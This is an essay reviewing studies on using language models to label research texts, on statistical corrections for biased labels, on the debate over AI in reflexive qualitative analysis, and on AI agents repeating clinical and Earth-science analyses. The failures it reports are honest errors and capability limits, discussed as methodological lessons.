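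Wang and Song (2026) show in *When the Text Is Silent* how such unequal errors arise in current models. They wrote short texts about ordinary people and gave some of them the names of celebrities. The models had to record what each text stated or implied about the person's occupation, age and country, and to answer "cannot determine" if it gave no evidence. When a text gave a celebrity's namesake a different occupation, such as plumber, all three models followed the text every time. When a text mentioned no occupation, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash correctly declined to give one. GPT-5.6 Luna filled in the celebrity's occupation in 17% of cases, but never filled one in for people with invented names. For example, it labelled a woman named Sheryl Crow an entertainer from a text about long walks and a vegetable garden.

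If researchers used GPT-5.6 Luna's labels to study whether newspapers mention famous people's jobs more often than other people's, the labels could produce that finding even if the newspapers treated everyone alike. Checking the labels against an encyclopedia would not expose the error, because 98.6% of the labels unsupported by the text were true of the celebrity.

The wording of the prompt did matter here. Luna's error rate for occupations rose from 17% to 26% when the prompt included a threat to remove inaccurate annotators from the project, and to 29% when it included an offer of a bonus for every definite answer. A one-sentence warning that the person might merely share a celebrity's name reduced the error rate to zero, as did hiding the names. But the warning also lowered Luna's accuracy on gender from 86% to 78% in texts that did indicate the person's gender.

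### How accurate labels create a false difference

Suppose a researcher has 5,000 posts from each of two online forums and wants to know which forum contains more hostile posts. In truth, 30% of the posts in each are hostile. The model finds 90% of the hostile posts in both forums. It wrongly flags 10% of the harmless posts in forum A and 15% in forum B, perhaps because the people in B tease one another more. If *p* is the true rate, *s* the share of hostile posts that the model finds and *f* the share of harmless posts that it wrongly flags, the measured rate is

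measured rate = *s* · *p* + *f* · (1 − *p*).

This gives 0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.7, or 34%, for A and 0.9 × 0.3 + 0.15 × 0.7, or 37.5%, for B. The model labels 90% of the posts in A and 86.5% in B correctly, which most researchers would consider good, but its labels show a difference of 3.5 percentage points where none exists.

The standard error of the difference, which measures how much it would vary from sample to sample, is

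√(0.34 × 0.66 / 5,000 + 0.375 × 0.625 / 5,000) ≈ 0.0096,

or just under one point. The false difference is about 3.7 standard errors from zero, so a test would give a *p*-value below 0.001. Labelling more posts makes this worse. With 500 posts per forum, the same difference would be only 1.2 standard errors from zero, and few people would take it seriously. With 50,000, it would be 11.6. The standard error reflects only the luck of which posts were in the sample, and the model's bias does not shrink as the sample grows.

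Errors that cancel out overall can do the same damage. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) gives a short derivation. Let *Z* be 1 for one group and 0 for the other, and let *ε* be the model's error. In a large sample, a regression on the model's labels gives

estimated difference = true difference + Cov(*Z*, *ε*) / Var(*Z*).

If the groups are equally large and the model scores one *δ*/2 too high and the other *δ*/2 too low, the average error is zero. But the estimate is still off by *δ*, which is the covariance (*δ*/4) divided by the variance of *Z* (1/4).

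The pattern of errors can therefore matter more than their number. *Benchmark Illusion* (2026) simulated a drug trial in which the true effect on adverse events, measured as a regression coefficient, was 1.0. Labels from an annotator who made random errors gave an estimate of 0.62. Two other annotators made fewer errors overall, but mainly in one arm of the trial, and their labels gave estimates of 0.37 and 1.43. Random errors push an estimate towards zero in a predictable way, but systematic errors can push it in either direction, depending on the labeller. *Two Wrongs, No Right* (2026) warns that a researcher who changes models halfway through a project may therefore reverse the conclusion even if the analysis stays the same.

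### Correcting the rate with human labels

The researcher can remove the false difference by measuring the model's errors. She draws a separate random sample of 500 posts from each forum and has people label them. The model labels them too. For each post she subtracts the model's label from the human one, which gives 1 for a hostile post the model missed, −1 for a harmless post it flagged, and 0 where the two agree. She then adds the average of these differences to the model's rate for that forum. On average, this gives:

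| | Forum A | Forum B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's rate | 34.0% | 37.5% | 3.5 points |
| Hostile posts missed | +3.0 | +3.0 | |
| Harmless posts flagged | −7.0 | −10.5 | |
| Corrected rate | 30.0% | 30.0% | 0 |

She does not need to know why the model flags teasing, and she never repairs a single label among the 10,000. But the correction comes from a small sample, so it is uncertain. The differences vary around their average with a variance of about 0.098 in A and 0.129 in B. The standard error of the corrected comparison is

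√(0.0096² + 0.098/500 + 0.129/500) ≈ 0.023,

and the 95% interval is about plus or minus 4.6 points. With the uncorrected labels the interval was plus or minus 1.9 points, but it was centred on the wrong value.

If the researcher had used only the 1,000 human labels, the interval would have been plus or minus 5.7 points. Adding the model's labels improves precision as much as about 270 extra human labels per forum would. This gain depends on the quality of the model's labels. If the model had labelled posts by tossing a coin, the differences between its labels and the human ones would have varied more than the human labels did, and the corrected interval would have been plus or minus 8.6 points, which is wider than the interval without the model.

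Design-based supervised learning, which Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023), in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, introduced, extends this idea to regressions. The researcher picks texts for human labelling at random, with a known probability *π*. A prediction *g* for every text comes from a statistical model that learns, from the texts with human labels, how far to rely on the language model's label and on other facts about the text. Each text then gets the value

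*g* + (*R* / *π*) · (*Y* − *g*),

where *Y* is the human label and *R* is 1 if the text has one and 0 if it does not. The regression uses these values instead of the labels. Suppose people label one text in ten, and one of them rejects a text for which *g* is 1. That text gets the value 1 + 10 × (0 − 1), or −9. This is absurd as a description of the text, but the text has to stand in for nine others that nobody checked, and over the whole collection the values average out correctly.

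Egami and colleagues prove that the corrected estimates approach the truth in large samples, however biased the model's labels are, as long as every text had a known, nonzero chance of getting a human label. Better labels only make the estimates more precise. The correction is necessary even when the labels are good. In one of their simulations with 90% accurate labels, the uncorrected 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only 40% of the time.

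### Fewer false positives, more missed effects

Baumann and colleagues tried 21 ways of using human labels. Simply replacing some of the model's labels with human ones left false positives at 30% or more, because most of the biased labels remained. Design-based supervised learning greatly reduced false positives, as did the method from *Can Unconfident LLM Annotations Be Used for Confident Conclusions?* (2024). In that method, people label more of the texts on which the model is likely to be wrong, and the analysis allows for this uneven sampling. With only 100 human labels, this method kept false positives at the intended 5%.

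In exchange, both methods missed more real effects than the uncorrected mixture did, by up to 60 percentage points. In the forum example, if posts in B really were hostile 3.5 points more often, the corrected analysis would detect this only about a third of the time, because the difference is 1.5 standard errors. With perfect labels for all 10,000 posts, the researcher would almost always detect it. The uncorrected analysis looks more sensitive partly because it ignores a source of uncertainty. This makes its intervals too narrow, which also produces its false positives.

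Surprisingly, 1,000 human labels alone led to fewer wrong conclusions, on average, than any method that also used a model. The overall risk of a wrong conclusion was about 20%. Baumann and colleagues conclude that researchers should put human labels first. However, 1,000 texts could make up as much as 70% of a dataset in this comparison, which leaves the model little to add. A model is more useful when there are hundreds of thousands of texts and its labels are good. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) cites work by Ludwig and colleagues in which combining model and human labels gave more precise estimates than human labels alone, with larger gains for more reliable models. The paper suggests having experts label 5% to 10% of the texts.

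None of these methods stops a researcher from trying several models, correcting each one and reporting the result she likes best. Thomas and colleagues propose that researchers register their prompt and analysis in advance, then run them on the next suitable model released, which nobody could have tried beforehand. In their tests, 49 of 67 false effects disappeared with the next model. The average wait for a new model was about two weeks.

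### The model as a calibrated instrument

A language model that makes errors can still be useful for labelling texts if researchers measure its error rates on the data they are studying. In the same way, a thermometer that reads two degrees too high indoors and four degrees too high outdoors is useful to someone who has measured both errors. The rate at which a model wrongly flags posts in one forum can't be used to estimate its rate in another, and a benchmark score can't be used to estimate either. Researchers also have to measure the errors again on a new sample when they change the model version or the prompt.

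The model's own confidence can't replace these measurements. Ibrahim and Zaki also tested Jev, a commercial model that returns a probability for every possible label instead of writing text. On the empathy task, it was at least 90% confident in its labels for 78% of the conversations, but only 38% of those labels were correct. On a task about Indian English dialect, its confidence was more accurate than that of any other model in the main comparison. A researcher could not have known on which task Jev's confidence was more accurate without human labels for both.

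The people who label the sample should not see the model's answers first. In an experiment with 350 annotators, *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* found that people who saw a model's suggestions tended to adopt them, which made the model appear more accurate than it was. If the annotators accepted every suggestion, the human and model labels would never differ, and the correction would change nothing.

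Human labels also contain errors. In *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels*, Chew and Williams (2026) add a second correction for this. Two people label each text in the sample, and an expert decides the correct label for a random subset, with texts more likely to be selected if the two people disagreed. The expert's decisions correct the human labels, which then correct the model's. In their simulations, this reduced the typical error of the estimates by 10% to 17% compared with using the expert's decisions alone.

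The guarantee for the corrected estimate does not depend on the model understanding anything. This counts against the premise that a system must comprehend material to analyse it reliably. People who understand the posts still have to read a sample, but they need to read only 1,000 to correct a comparison of 10,000. They would not need to read many more if there were a million, because the precision of the correction depends on the size of their sample and hardly at all on the size of the collection.

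The guarantee covers rates and regression coefficients, not the labels of individual texts. A researcher still has to read a post before quoting it as an example of hostility or reporting its author to a moderator. The guarantee also assumes that the careful human label is correct. When readers disagree about what an interview means, and consider their disagreement part of the research, there is no agreed label to base the correction on.

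## Qualitative researchers who reject AI analysis

Some researchers who study interviews do not want an agreed label for each passage, because they regard their own interpretation as the result of the research. In December 2025 a group of them published an open letter against using language models for this work, *We Reject the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence for Reflexive Qualitative Research* (Jowsey, Braun and colleagues, 2025). The letter, signed by 419 researchers from 32 countries, calls for a ban because models lack comprehension, without first showing that they make too many mistakes.

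### Reflexive thematic analysis

Thematic analysis is a family of methods for analysing patterns in interviews and other texts. The researcher attaches short labels, called codes, to passages and organises the material into themes. The psychologists Virginia Braun and Victoria Clarke, two of the letter's five authors, described their version in a 2006 paper that had more than 190,000 citations by March 2024. They now call it reflexive thematic analysis, because researchers have to examine how their background and assumptions shape what they see in the data.

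*A critical review of the reporting of reflexive thematic analysis* (Braun and Clarke, 2024) distinguishes the reflexive approach from two other kinds of thematic analysis. In coding-reliability approaches, several people apply the same codebook independently, and a statistic measures how often they agree. Codebook approaches, such as framework analysis, also use fairly fixed categories but put less weight on agreement. A reflexive analyst works without a codebook, changing her codes as she gets to know the material and developing themes at the end.

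The themes also make a point about participants' lives rather than just name a topic. "Effects on family life" is a topic, and a researcher could have chosen it before the first interview. In *Supporting best practice in reflexive thematic analysis reporting in Palliative Medicine*, Braun and Clarke (2024) contrast such topics with themes from an Australian study of parents whose children had life-limiting conditions. "Trapped inside the house" was about the parents' isolation from their community and from work, and "living with the shadow" was about the likelihood that their child would die. Another analyst might have made different points from the same passages.

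Braun and Clarke deny that coding can be accurate or inaccurate, because they hold that the data contain no fixed meaning to compare it with. On their view, high agreement between two coders does not show that the coders have found the right meaning, because there isn't one. Braun and Clarke also reject asking participants to confirm that an analysis is faithful, although participants' comments can lead to further insight.

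*When Antibiotics Are Refused* shows how this works in practice. It is a study of what happens in Jordan when patients ask for antibiotics and do not get them. One researcher led the coding, and a second read six early transcripts and discussed them with her colleague. They used their disagreements to reconsider their assumptions and the boundaries of their codes. They neither tried to resolve the disagreements nor calculated an agreement statistic.

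Reflexive thematic analysis still has standards. An analyst breaches them if she misquotes an interviewee, ignores half the transcripts or builds a theme on passages that do not support it. Braun and Clarke also expect her to explain her assumptions and choose procedures that fit them. But if reliability means how dependably a method gives correct results, it applies to her quotations and does not clearly apply to her themes.

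### Three reasons for a ban

The letter's first reason is that a language model only simulates intelligence and cannot make meaning. In a passage quoted in *Can machines perform a qualitative data analysis?* (De Paoli, 2025), the letter says that models work by statistical prediction "without any understanding of the world". The second reason is that people should do this research. The third is the technology's harm to the environment and to the workers, many in the Global South, who filter toxic material out of training data. The signatories conclude that models are inappropriate in every phase of a reflexive analysis, including the initial coding.

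The first reason is a claim about comprehension, but "making meaning" is as ambiguous as "understanding". In some senses of the phrase, a model could be unable to make meaning and still read a transcript well. Nguyen and Welch make a stronger claim in *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Qualitative Data Analysis*. They call the interpretation of meaning "an inherently human capability" and argue that the models' limits come from the way these networks generate text, so neither larger models nor better prompts will remove them. De Paoli replies that such an impossibility claim needs a proof, and that nobody has supplied one.

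The second reason depends less on comprehension. Jowsey and colleagues say that the method requires a "subjective, positioned, and reflexive researcher". If a researcher published a colleague's analysis of the interviews as her own reflexive analysis, that description would be false even if the colleague had understood the interviews fully. But the colleague could publish the analysis under his own name, with an account of how his background shaped it. To deny a model the same option, the signatories need to add that it has no standpoint of its own to examine, which is close to saying that it has no conscious understanding.

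A model's reading reflects the texts it learned from, and the model will describe its assumptions if asked. But models' explanations of their own arithmetic can differ from the mechanisms that produced the answer, so there is little reason to trust such a description. This is a practical obstacle to machine reflexivity, even if a model could have a standpoint.

The harms would be just as serious if models understood every word, and they count equally against using a model to search for a proof or label a million posts. The signatories regard ethical and methodological concerns as connected, but they describe this reason as more ethical than methodological, in a passage that Glessmer (2026) quotes with approval in *Currently reading Jowsey et al. (2025)*. A researcher may well decide that the harm outweighs the benefit of using a model, but that decision would cover all her work, so it cannot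 explain why she should exclude models from reflexive analysis in particular.

### Using a model without handing over the analysis

Even if a model cannot make meaning, that does not mean researchers must not use one. They already use tools that cannot make meaning, such as search functions. The antibiotics researchers used NVivo to organise and retrieve coded passages, without anyone concluding that the program had interpreted the interviews.

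Researchers who reject AI analysis can answer that a model does much more than retrieve passages. In Braun and Clarke's method, coding is already interpretation, and themes are developed from the codes. If a researcher uses a model for the first round of coding, its output shapes which passages stand out and how they are described. She also misses the slow reading that would have familiarized her with the material, and may be unable to tell when a plausible theme leaves out something important.

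Friese, Nguyen-Trung and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Positions*, reply that a model can support a reflexive analysis if the researcher uses it critically and keeps close control. They compare models to the software that qualitative researchers already use. They argue that researchers who reject models altogether misunderstand how people work with them, and that such a rejection would cut qualitative research off from developments in other fields.

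Two of them, Nguyen-Trung and Friese, have also challenged the assumption that coding is essential. Glessmer (2026) summarises their argument in a blog post, *Currently reading Nguyen-Trung & Friese (2026)*. People code because they cannot hold dozens of interviews in their heads at once. A model does not have this problem, so asking it to imitate line-by-line coding makes little sense. Many common prompts also ask for something a model cannot do. If a prompt tells it to "familiarise yourself" with the data, for example, it is unclear who would become familiar with the data.

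Nguyen-Trung and Friese suggest that researchers question their data by talking with a model. The model provides quotations, summaries and contrasting views, while the researcher decides what they mean and checks them against the transcripts. They point out that researchers already think with the help of books, diagrams and colleagues. Glessmer likes the idea of using a model to find half-remembered quotations, but distrusts its summaries, because a tired researcher with a deadline may accept anything that sounds plausible.

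Greenhalgh (2026), in *Reflexive Qualitative Research and Generative AI*, shares the signatories' concerns about meaning, bias and the environment but not their conclusion. She proposes asking who has epistemic authority, the final say over what counts as a finding and why. This question distinguishes analysis led by a model from analysis led by a person who uses one. She recommends governance instead of a ban to address the environmental and ethical risks.

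The distinction is useful, but a researcher can formally have the final say without exercising it. If a model proposes eight themes and she approves them all after a quick look, the interpretation is the model's, even though she had the authority to reject it. The experiment in which annotators tended to adopt a model's suggestions shows how easily this can happen. She could guard against it by writing down her own interpretation before consulting the model.

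*Should generative AI be used in reflexive qualitative research?* (Ibrahim, Nelson and Voyer, 2026) describes uses that fit this order of work. A model can suggest alternative readings, look for cases that contradict a theme and help a researcher test how far her interpretation extends. Suppose a mother says, "You get used to not going out," and the researcher hears resignation. A model might suggest pride in coping. The researcher can return to the transcript, reject the suggestion and still understand her own reading better. Because a wrong suggestion can still help her, the model can be less reliable here than when its labels go straight into a regression.

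Ibrahim, Nelson and Voyer also object to treating "generative AI" as one thing. Many models are open, and a researcher can run them on her own computer, which helps keep interviews private. They ask researchers to document their prompts, look for bias in the model and test results on material they had set aside. Such testing doesn't fit easily with Braun and Clarke's method. A researcher can check whether a theme also helps her make sense of new interviews, but testing whether the theme is correct would apply a standard that the method rejects.

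Goh (2026) makes a similar case in *Qualitative researchers' AI rejection is based on identity, not reason*. He runs a company that sells an AI platform for qualitative research, so he has a financial interest in the outcome. His main example is a study of 371 transcripts of schoolchildren's discussions, in which a model's judgments about where the children were reasoning matched those of expert analysts 96% of the time. In one disagreement, the model had classified a child's personal story as evidence for an argument. The analysts had dismissed the story, and they then had to reconsider what counts as reasoning.

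A reader replied below the article that anyone who judges quality by agreement between coders has misunderstood reflexive analysis. That objection rules out the 96% agreement as evidence of quality, but the child's story is a better argument for Goh, because the disagreement had the effect that reflexive researchers want from a colleague. It is one example, and a human colleague might have raised the same point. However, the researchers estimated that two assistants would have needed most of an academic year to analyse the transcripts, and few teams can afford that.

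### Principle or evidence

*Why We Should Reject to Reject the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) opposes the entire ban. It argues that the letter presents a philosophical doctrine about minds as if it were a point about method, and that a ban would replace discussion of methods with dogma.

De Paoli's Turing paper develops this criticism. In 1950 Alan Turing replaced the question of whether machines can think with a test of how they perform in conversation. De Paoli likewise wants to replace the question of whether machines can do qualitative analysis. He would ask instead whether a person and a model working together can produce results close enough to a human analyst's. He thinks researchers should answer this by experiment, changing the prompts and the division of labour until the system works or has clearly failed. He also argues that understanding is a poor basis for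 ruling out a method, because nobody can observe it directly in other people either.

He gives a similar answer to critics, including Teixeira, Tschopp and Jobin (2025) in *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Qualitative Research Methods*, who object that nobody can see how a model reaches its output. He points out that people board aeroplanes without knowing how they work. But passengers have good evidence that aeroplanes are safe, because everyone can tell whether a flight has landed safely. No comparable event shows whether an interpretation of an interview is right, so a track record is much harder to establish.

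The letter's authors have responded only briefly to critics. De Paoli reports that Deborah Lupton, one of the five, answered comments in an online post with the rhetorical question "AI Worship: the new Religion". Jowsey presented the case for the ban in a webinar, according to Bond University's *Bond presentation* (2025). A fuller answer follows from Braun and Clarke's account of their method. If a reflexive analysis is by definition the researcher's own reading, no experiment can show that a model has produced one. De Paoli's demand for evidence is fair when opponents of AI analysis say that models cannot find implicit meanings or that they invent quotations, but it does not answer an objection based on this definition.

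### One set of interviews, two machine analyses

Some of the letter's supporters have also offered evidence. Jowsey, Stapleton and colleagues (2025), in *Frankenstein, thematic analysis and generative artificial intelligence*, gave Microsoft's Copilot five open datasets that people had already analysed and compared the results with the published ones. De Paoli repeated the exercise on one of these datasets, a set of interviews and focus groups covering 12 parents with traits of borderline personality disorder and 21 practitioners who work with such parents.

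The first test used a single long prompt to have Copilot carry out every phase of a thematic analysis on the whole dataset. Copilot produced eight themes, all about the parents and none about the practitioners. De Paoli divided the work into steps and used GPT-4o.

1. The model coded each interview separately and attached a quotation to each code.
2. It compared the lists of codes in pairs and merged duplicates, which reduced 273 codes to 84.
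3. It grouped the remaining codes into themes, with the parents and practitioners analysed separately in some runs and together in another.

De Paoli then searched the transcripts for a sample of 21 of the 273 quotations. The table compares them with the quotations in the published study and in Copilot's output.

| Analysis | Quotations checked | Exact | Altered or shortened | Fabricated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
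| Published human study | 60 | 57 | 3 | 0 |
| Copilot, one prompt | 8 | 0 | 1 | 7 |
| GPT-4o, in steps | 21 | 17 | 4 | 0 |

De Paoli cites the Copilot figures. The researchers replaced the supplementary tables containing their quotation counts in November 2025 (Jowsey, Stapleton and colleagues, 2025, *Correction*), so his figures may come from the earlier version.

De Paoli describes all 21 quotations in his sample as verbatim, but the model had left words out of four. In the one he prints, it joined two parts of a practitioner's remark about childcare without marking the gap. The sample is also small. Even if it was random, up to about 13% of the 273 quotations could be fabricated without any appearing in it. Still, the improvement over Copilot is large, and it shows that one badly designed test is weak evidence of what language models can do. De Paoli also changed the model, so the comparison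 does not show how much of the improvement came from the steps.

The themes are harder to compare. De Paoli found counterparts for nine of the 11 human themes he lists, and thinks the run on both groups together filled the gaps. Some of the matches are loose, such as "Lack of insight" with "Professional Support Challenges". He also matched the human theme "Accessible not just available" with the model's "Support Systems and Community". The human theme means that a service can exist and still be out of reach for a parent. The model's label only names a topic, so by Braun and Clarke's distinction it loses much of what made the human version a theme.

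The published study is also a poor benchmark for reflexive analysis. Its two coders used a shared thematic framework and discussed the results with parents at the end, so it is closer to the codebook approaches. Even if both machine analyses had matched it perfectly, that would have shown nothing about the method the letter defends.

### What a comparison can prove

Some parts of any thematic analysis can be checked for correctness. Quotations must appear in the transcript, and an analysis that claims to cover two groups must include both. Copilot took most of its material from the first two or three pages of text, which is a fault under any theory of meaning. Comparisons can measure such failures, and a high failure rate is a good reason not to use a system.

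If two careful researchers would build different themes from the same interviews, a model that disagrees with one of them has not necessarily failed, and a model that agrees may only have found the obvious themes. A fair comparison would need at least a second human team whose themes could also be checked against the original ones. If the model matched nine of 11 themes and the second team matched only six, the model would be closer to the original analysis than the second team was. If the second team matched all 11, the model would be the outlier, but neither result would show which analysis was best.

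The same caution applies to *Generative Artificial Intelligence for Qualitative Methods in Health Research* (Gierbolini-Rivera, Franco Silva and colleagues, 2026), which reviewed studies of AI in qualitative health research. AI agreement with human analysts often exceeded 80% for descriptive themes but fell to about 30% for culturally nuanced ones. People probably agree less about nuanced themes too, so the fall does not measure the models' errors. But if models regularly miss what a phrase means in a particular community, a researcher who relies on them will miss it too, and someone from that community could point out the mistake.

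A comparison could also test whether a model is useful to a reflexive researcher. Two groups of analysts could work on the same interviews, with alternative readings suggested by a model in one group and by a human colleague in the other. The experimenters could count how often each analyst changed a theme and went back to the transcripts, and ask experienced readers to judge the finished accounts without knowing which group produced them. Those readers would disagree, and their preferences would not prove that an account was correct, but they would provide some evidence about whether the model had helped.

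### Where the argument applies

For reflexive analysis, the signatories have a good argument that holds even if models make no mistakes. If the product is a particular researcher's interpretation, with an account of how she reached it, then a model's analysis is a different product, however reliable the model is. It might still be worth reading, but readers would have to judge it by its fit with the interviews, without a researcher's account of how she reached it.

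The letter's scope is less clear. De Paoli reads it as a claim about all qualitative research, because the second reason it gives is that such research should remain "a distinctly human practice". However, its formal conclusion is about reflexive approaches, and the letter accepts that machines can do word-counting techniques such as content analysis. Plenty of work that cites Braun and Clarke is not reflexive in their sense. They reviewed 31 papers in one health journal and found that only two described their method as reflexive and that topic summaries were common. They thought framework analysis would have suited several of the papers better.

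A hospital that has interviewed 400 patients may want to know how many missed an appointment because of transport. Researchers can define what counts in a codebook, have two people apply it independently, then measure a model's errors against their labels and correct for them. The hospital needs a count rather than anyone's personal reading of the interviews, so it loses nothing if a model does most of the labelling and the corrected figure is right. The signatories' objections about meaning therefore don't apply to this task, although the one about environmental and human harm does.

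The same researcher could also choose 40 of the interviews and write a reflexive analysis of what it is like to depend on other people for a lift. Braun and Clarke consider it incoherent to mix the two approaches in a single thematic analysis, so she would have to present them as separate analyses. A model could help her count the missed appointments in all 400 interviews, while she read the 40 herself.

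## Clinical and Earth science data: limiting the model by stage and by tool

Researchers who analyse measurements can also divide the work between a person and a model. If they doubt the model's grasp of their field, they can let it run a whole analysis and then check the stages where it tends to fail, or they can let it choose only among tools that specialists have written and tested. Two studies from 2026 show how well these limits work, one with records of eye patients and the other with a simulation of the Earth's rivers and land surface.

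### An agent repeats a published eye study

Wu, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Performance, Failures, and Oversight of a Large Language Model Agent*, gave an agent data that Fu and other doctors had analysed years earlier. The data, from Moorfields Eye Hospital in London, covered 7,802 eyes with a form of macular degeneration, a disease that damages central vision and that doctors treat with repeated injections. The original study measured how long eyes took to reach good vision (at least 70 letters on a standard chart), how long they kept it, and how long they took to decline to 35 letters or fewer.

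The researchers used Claude Sonnet 4.6 through a chat window, a coding agent and a more autonomous agent called Cowork. In some runs, the model received only the data and had to propose research questions. In others, it received the three outcomes and had to write an analysis plan and carry it out. In the rest, it received a detailed plan and only had to carry it out. The researchers ran each combination of product and task three times, for 27 runs in total.

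The agent did well at the early stages. Two graders gave its 18 questions an average of 4.2 out of 5 for clinical importance, but 3.0 for novelty. Some of the more novel questions were impractical. One, about ethnic differences in outcomes, required information on patients' social circumstances that the dataset lacked. In all nine of its plans, the agent chose the right statistical methods and named the main variables.

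The agent's results were more uneven once it had to write code. The table compares its results for the first outcome, reaching good vision, with the published results.

| Result | Agent wrote the plan | Researchers supplied the plan |
|---|---|---|
| Runs that produced results | 9 of 9 | 8 of 9 |
| Median time close to the published one | 9 of 9 | 8 of 8 |
| Same number of eyes included | 2 of 9 | 7 of 8 |
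| Effect of starting vision close to the published one | 7 of 8 | 4 of 8 |

One of the agent's own scripts crashed before it could estimate the effect of starting vision, so the last row has eight runs in each column. A detailed plan made the agent much better at selecting the right eyes, but its estimates of the effect were wrong more often.

A good plan did not guarantee good code either. The agent's two most precise plans led to the worst programs, while its vaguest plan led to one that selected the correct eyes. Nine plans are too few to establish a pattern, but they show that approving a plan does not replace reading the code. The models that Mancoridis and colleagues tested were similarly better at defining concepts than at using them.

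### The 184 missing eyes

The published analysis of the first outcome included 5,978 eyes. When the agent wrote its own plan, seven of nine runs included only 5,794, including all six runs in the chat window and the coding agent. The agent had used a strict inequality where the original analysts had not, which excluded the 184 eyes whose values lay exactly on the limit. For example, *x* > 0 excludes cases where *x* is exactly 0, which *x* ≥ 0 would keep. The program ran without a warning, and the lower count looks just as plausible.

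Rerunning the analysis might not have revealed the problem. A researcher who had used the chat window and the coding agent three times each would have seen 5,794 six times, and would probably have trusted it more each time. With Cowork, she could have noticed a discrepancy, because two of its three runs gave 5,978, but she would still have had to read the code to find out why the numbers differed. When Wu and colleagues asked about the study without providing any files, the model could state the published figure, possibly with help from a web search, but it did not use that figure to check its own count.

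In this dataset the mistake had little effect on the result. Five of the runs with missing eyes estimated that each extra letter of starting vision multiplied the rate of reaching good vision by 1.075. Over five letters, that is a factor of 1.075⁵ ≈ 1.436, close to the published 1.434. The same mistake could seriously distort another study. Suppose 1,000 people arrive at an emergency department, 100 die on the first day and another 100 die within a month. If the code keeps only patients who survived more than zero days, it drops the first 100 deaths, and the death rate comes out as 100 in 900, or 11%, instead of 20%.

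The agent may not have made an error, since its instructions did not specify the limit. When the supplied plan specified it, seven of eight runs applied it correctly. A researcher can therefore prevent most such mismatches by writing "at least" or "more than" for every limit, and can also ask how many cases fall exactly on it.

### The variable that the plan excluded

The published hazard ratio of 1.434 means that, at any given time, eyes that started with five more letters were reaching good vision at a rate 43% higher than otherwise similar eyes. The plan supplied to the agent divided each eye's follow-up into intervals so that the analysis could account for changes over time. It also left the number of injections out of the formula and included the reason. The count builds up during follow-up, and doctors may adjust treatment to how the eye is doing, so the count can partly reflect the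 progress that the formula is supposed to explain.

Wu and colleagues report that in every run that divided the follow-up in this way, the agent copied the plan's structure but put the injection count into the formula, missing the instruction to leave it out. In four of the eight completed runs, the hazard ratio fell to between 1.22 and 1.26, which made starting vision look little more than half as important.

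Repeated runs would have exposed this problem, because the three chat runs gave 1.260, 1.219 and about 1.43. But a researcher who chose the majority answer would have been wrong.

Another error made the analysis look better than it was. In one run, Cowork wrote the analysis in Python instead of R and split the follow-up into 83,088 intervals, where the original analysis had 35,949. The concordance rose from 0.749 to 0.867. Concordance measures how often a model correctly predicts which of two eyes will reach an outcome first, with 0.5 expected from guessing and 1 for perfect prediction. The results alone would not have revealed the fault, but anyone who compared the interval counts would have noticed it.

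The same run got the second outcome backwards. It reported that eyes with better starting vision kept good vision for a shorter time, a result an eye doctor would have had good reason to doubt. In its written summary, the model called the result paradoxical and offered an explanation instead of checking for a mistake.

Of the 17 written summaries, eight were fully satisfactory, seven had a minor issue and two had serious ones. The other serious case claimed that one drug was better than another at helping eyes reach good vision, which the original study did not find. The reviewer judged the summaries partly by their agreement with the published paper, so some minor issues may not be mistakes. For example, one summary was marked down for reporting an effect of ethnicity that the paper does not mention.

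The published analysis also had weaknesses. It did not account for two eyes belonging to the same patient, and some of its variables violated the assumption that a hazard ratio stays constant over time. The agent's analyses had the same weaknesses, and none of the original runs tested whether the hazard ratios were constant. When the researchers later asked for diagnostic checks, the agent ran them in 17 of 18 runs. It could do the checks but did not run them unprompted, so a standard list of required checks would help.

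### A model that can only combine tested tools

*Can We Trust LLMs for Complex Earth System Model Analysis?* (Zhou, Qian and Leung, 2026) limits the language model by tool. Its system, ESFlow, gives the model a catalogue of 24 tools for studying rivers and land, with a short description of each tool's inputs and outputs. Specialists wrote the tools, which contain about 5,000 lines of code, and ESFlow does not let the model write analysis code itself.

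1. A scientist describes the analysis in ordinary language.
2. The model writes a short file that lists which tools to use, with what settings and in what order.
3. A separate program checks the file against the catalogue and rejects it if a tool or connection does not exist.
4. The program runs the tools and saves the file, so that anyone with the tools can repeat the analysis without a language model.

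The researchers compared this with letting the model write its own Python script. Six language models attempted each of seven tasks four times under both conditions, for a total of 168 runs per condition. The simplest task, summarising the flow of six rivers, took three steps. The hardest took 23 steps and compared simulated rain, evaporation and runoff in six river basins with observations. A run counted as correct only if its final numbers were identical to those of a reference analysis.

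Many coding agents read their own error messages and try again. To imitate this, Zhou and colleagues sent the model the error message from each crashed run and let it try up to three times to repair its work.

| Outcome (of 168 runs) | Own code, first attempt | Own code, after repair | Tools, first attempt | Tools, after repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 9 | 15 | 137 | 143 |
| Plausible but wrong | 27 | 66 | 8 | 8 |
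| Obviously wrong | 21 | 37 | 0 | 3 |
| Crashed or incomplete | 111 | 50 | 23 | 14 |

On the first attempt, 82% of runs with the tools were correct, against 5% of runs with the model's own code. The choice of model still mattered when the tools were used. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each succeeded in all 28 of their runs and Claude Opus 4.6 in 27, but the smaller o4-mini succeeded in only 18. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Phi-4, also small models, succeeded in 36 of their 56 runs combined and failed mostly on the two longest tasks.

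### Why repair can make matters worse

After repair, 61 of the crashed scripts ran to the end, but only six gave the correct result. Another 16 gave an obviously wrong result, and 39 gave a wrong but plausible one. A scientist who discards crashes and obviously wrong results is left with the plausible ones, whether correct or not. Before repair, 9 of 36 plausible results from the models' own code were correct (25%), compared with 15 of 81 after repair (19%). With the tools, about 95% of plausible results were correct both before and after repair.

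An error message shows where a program stopped, which helps the model correct a wrong file name or a missing import. A missed unit conversion or an omitted calculation step triggers no such message, so once the model has fixed the crash, the script can run to the end and produce a neat chart of wrong values. In one case, a model converted millimetres per second into millimetres per day by multiplying by 86.4 instead of 86,400, which made every value a thousand times too small.

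The three strongest models produced 26 of the 39 new plausible errors. Zhou and colleagues take this as a sign that greater capability makes repaired code more convincing without making it more correct. Stronger models may also be better at getting a crashed script to run, which would give them more chances to produce such errors.

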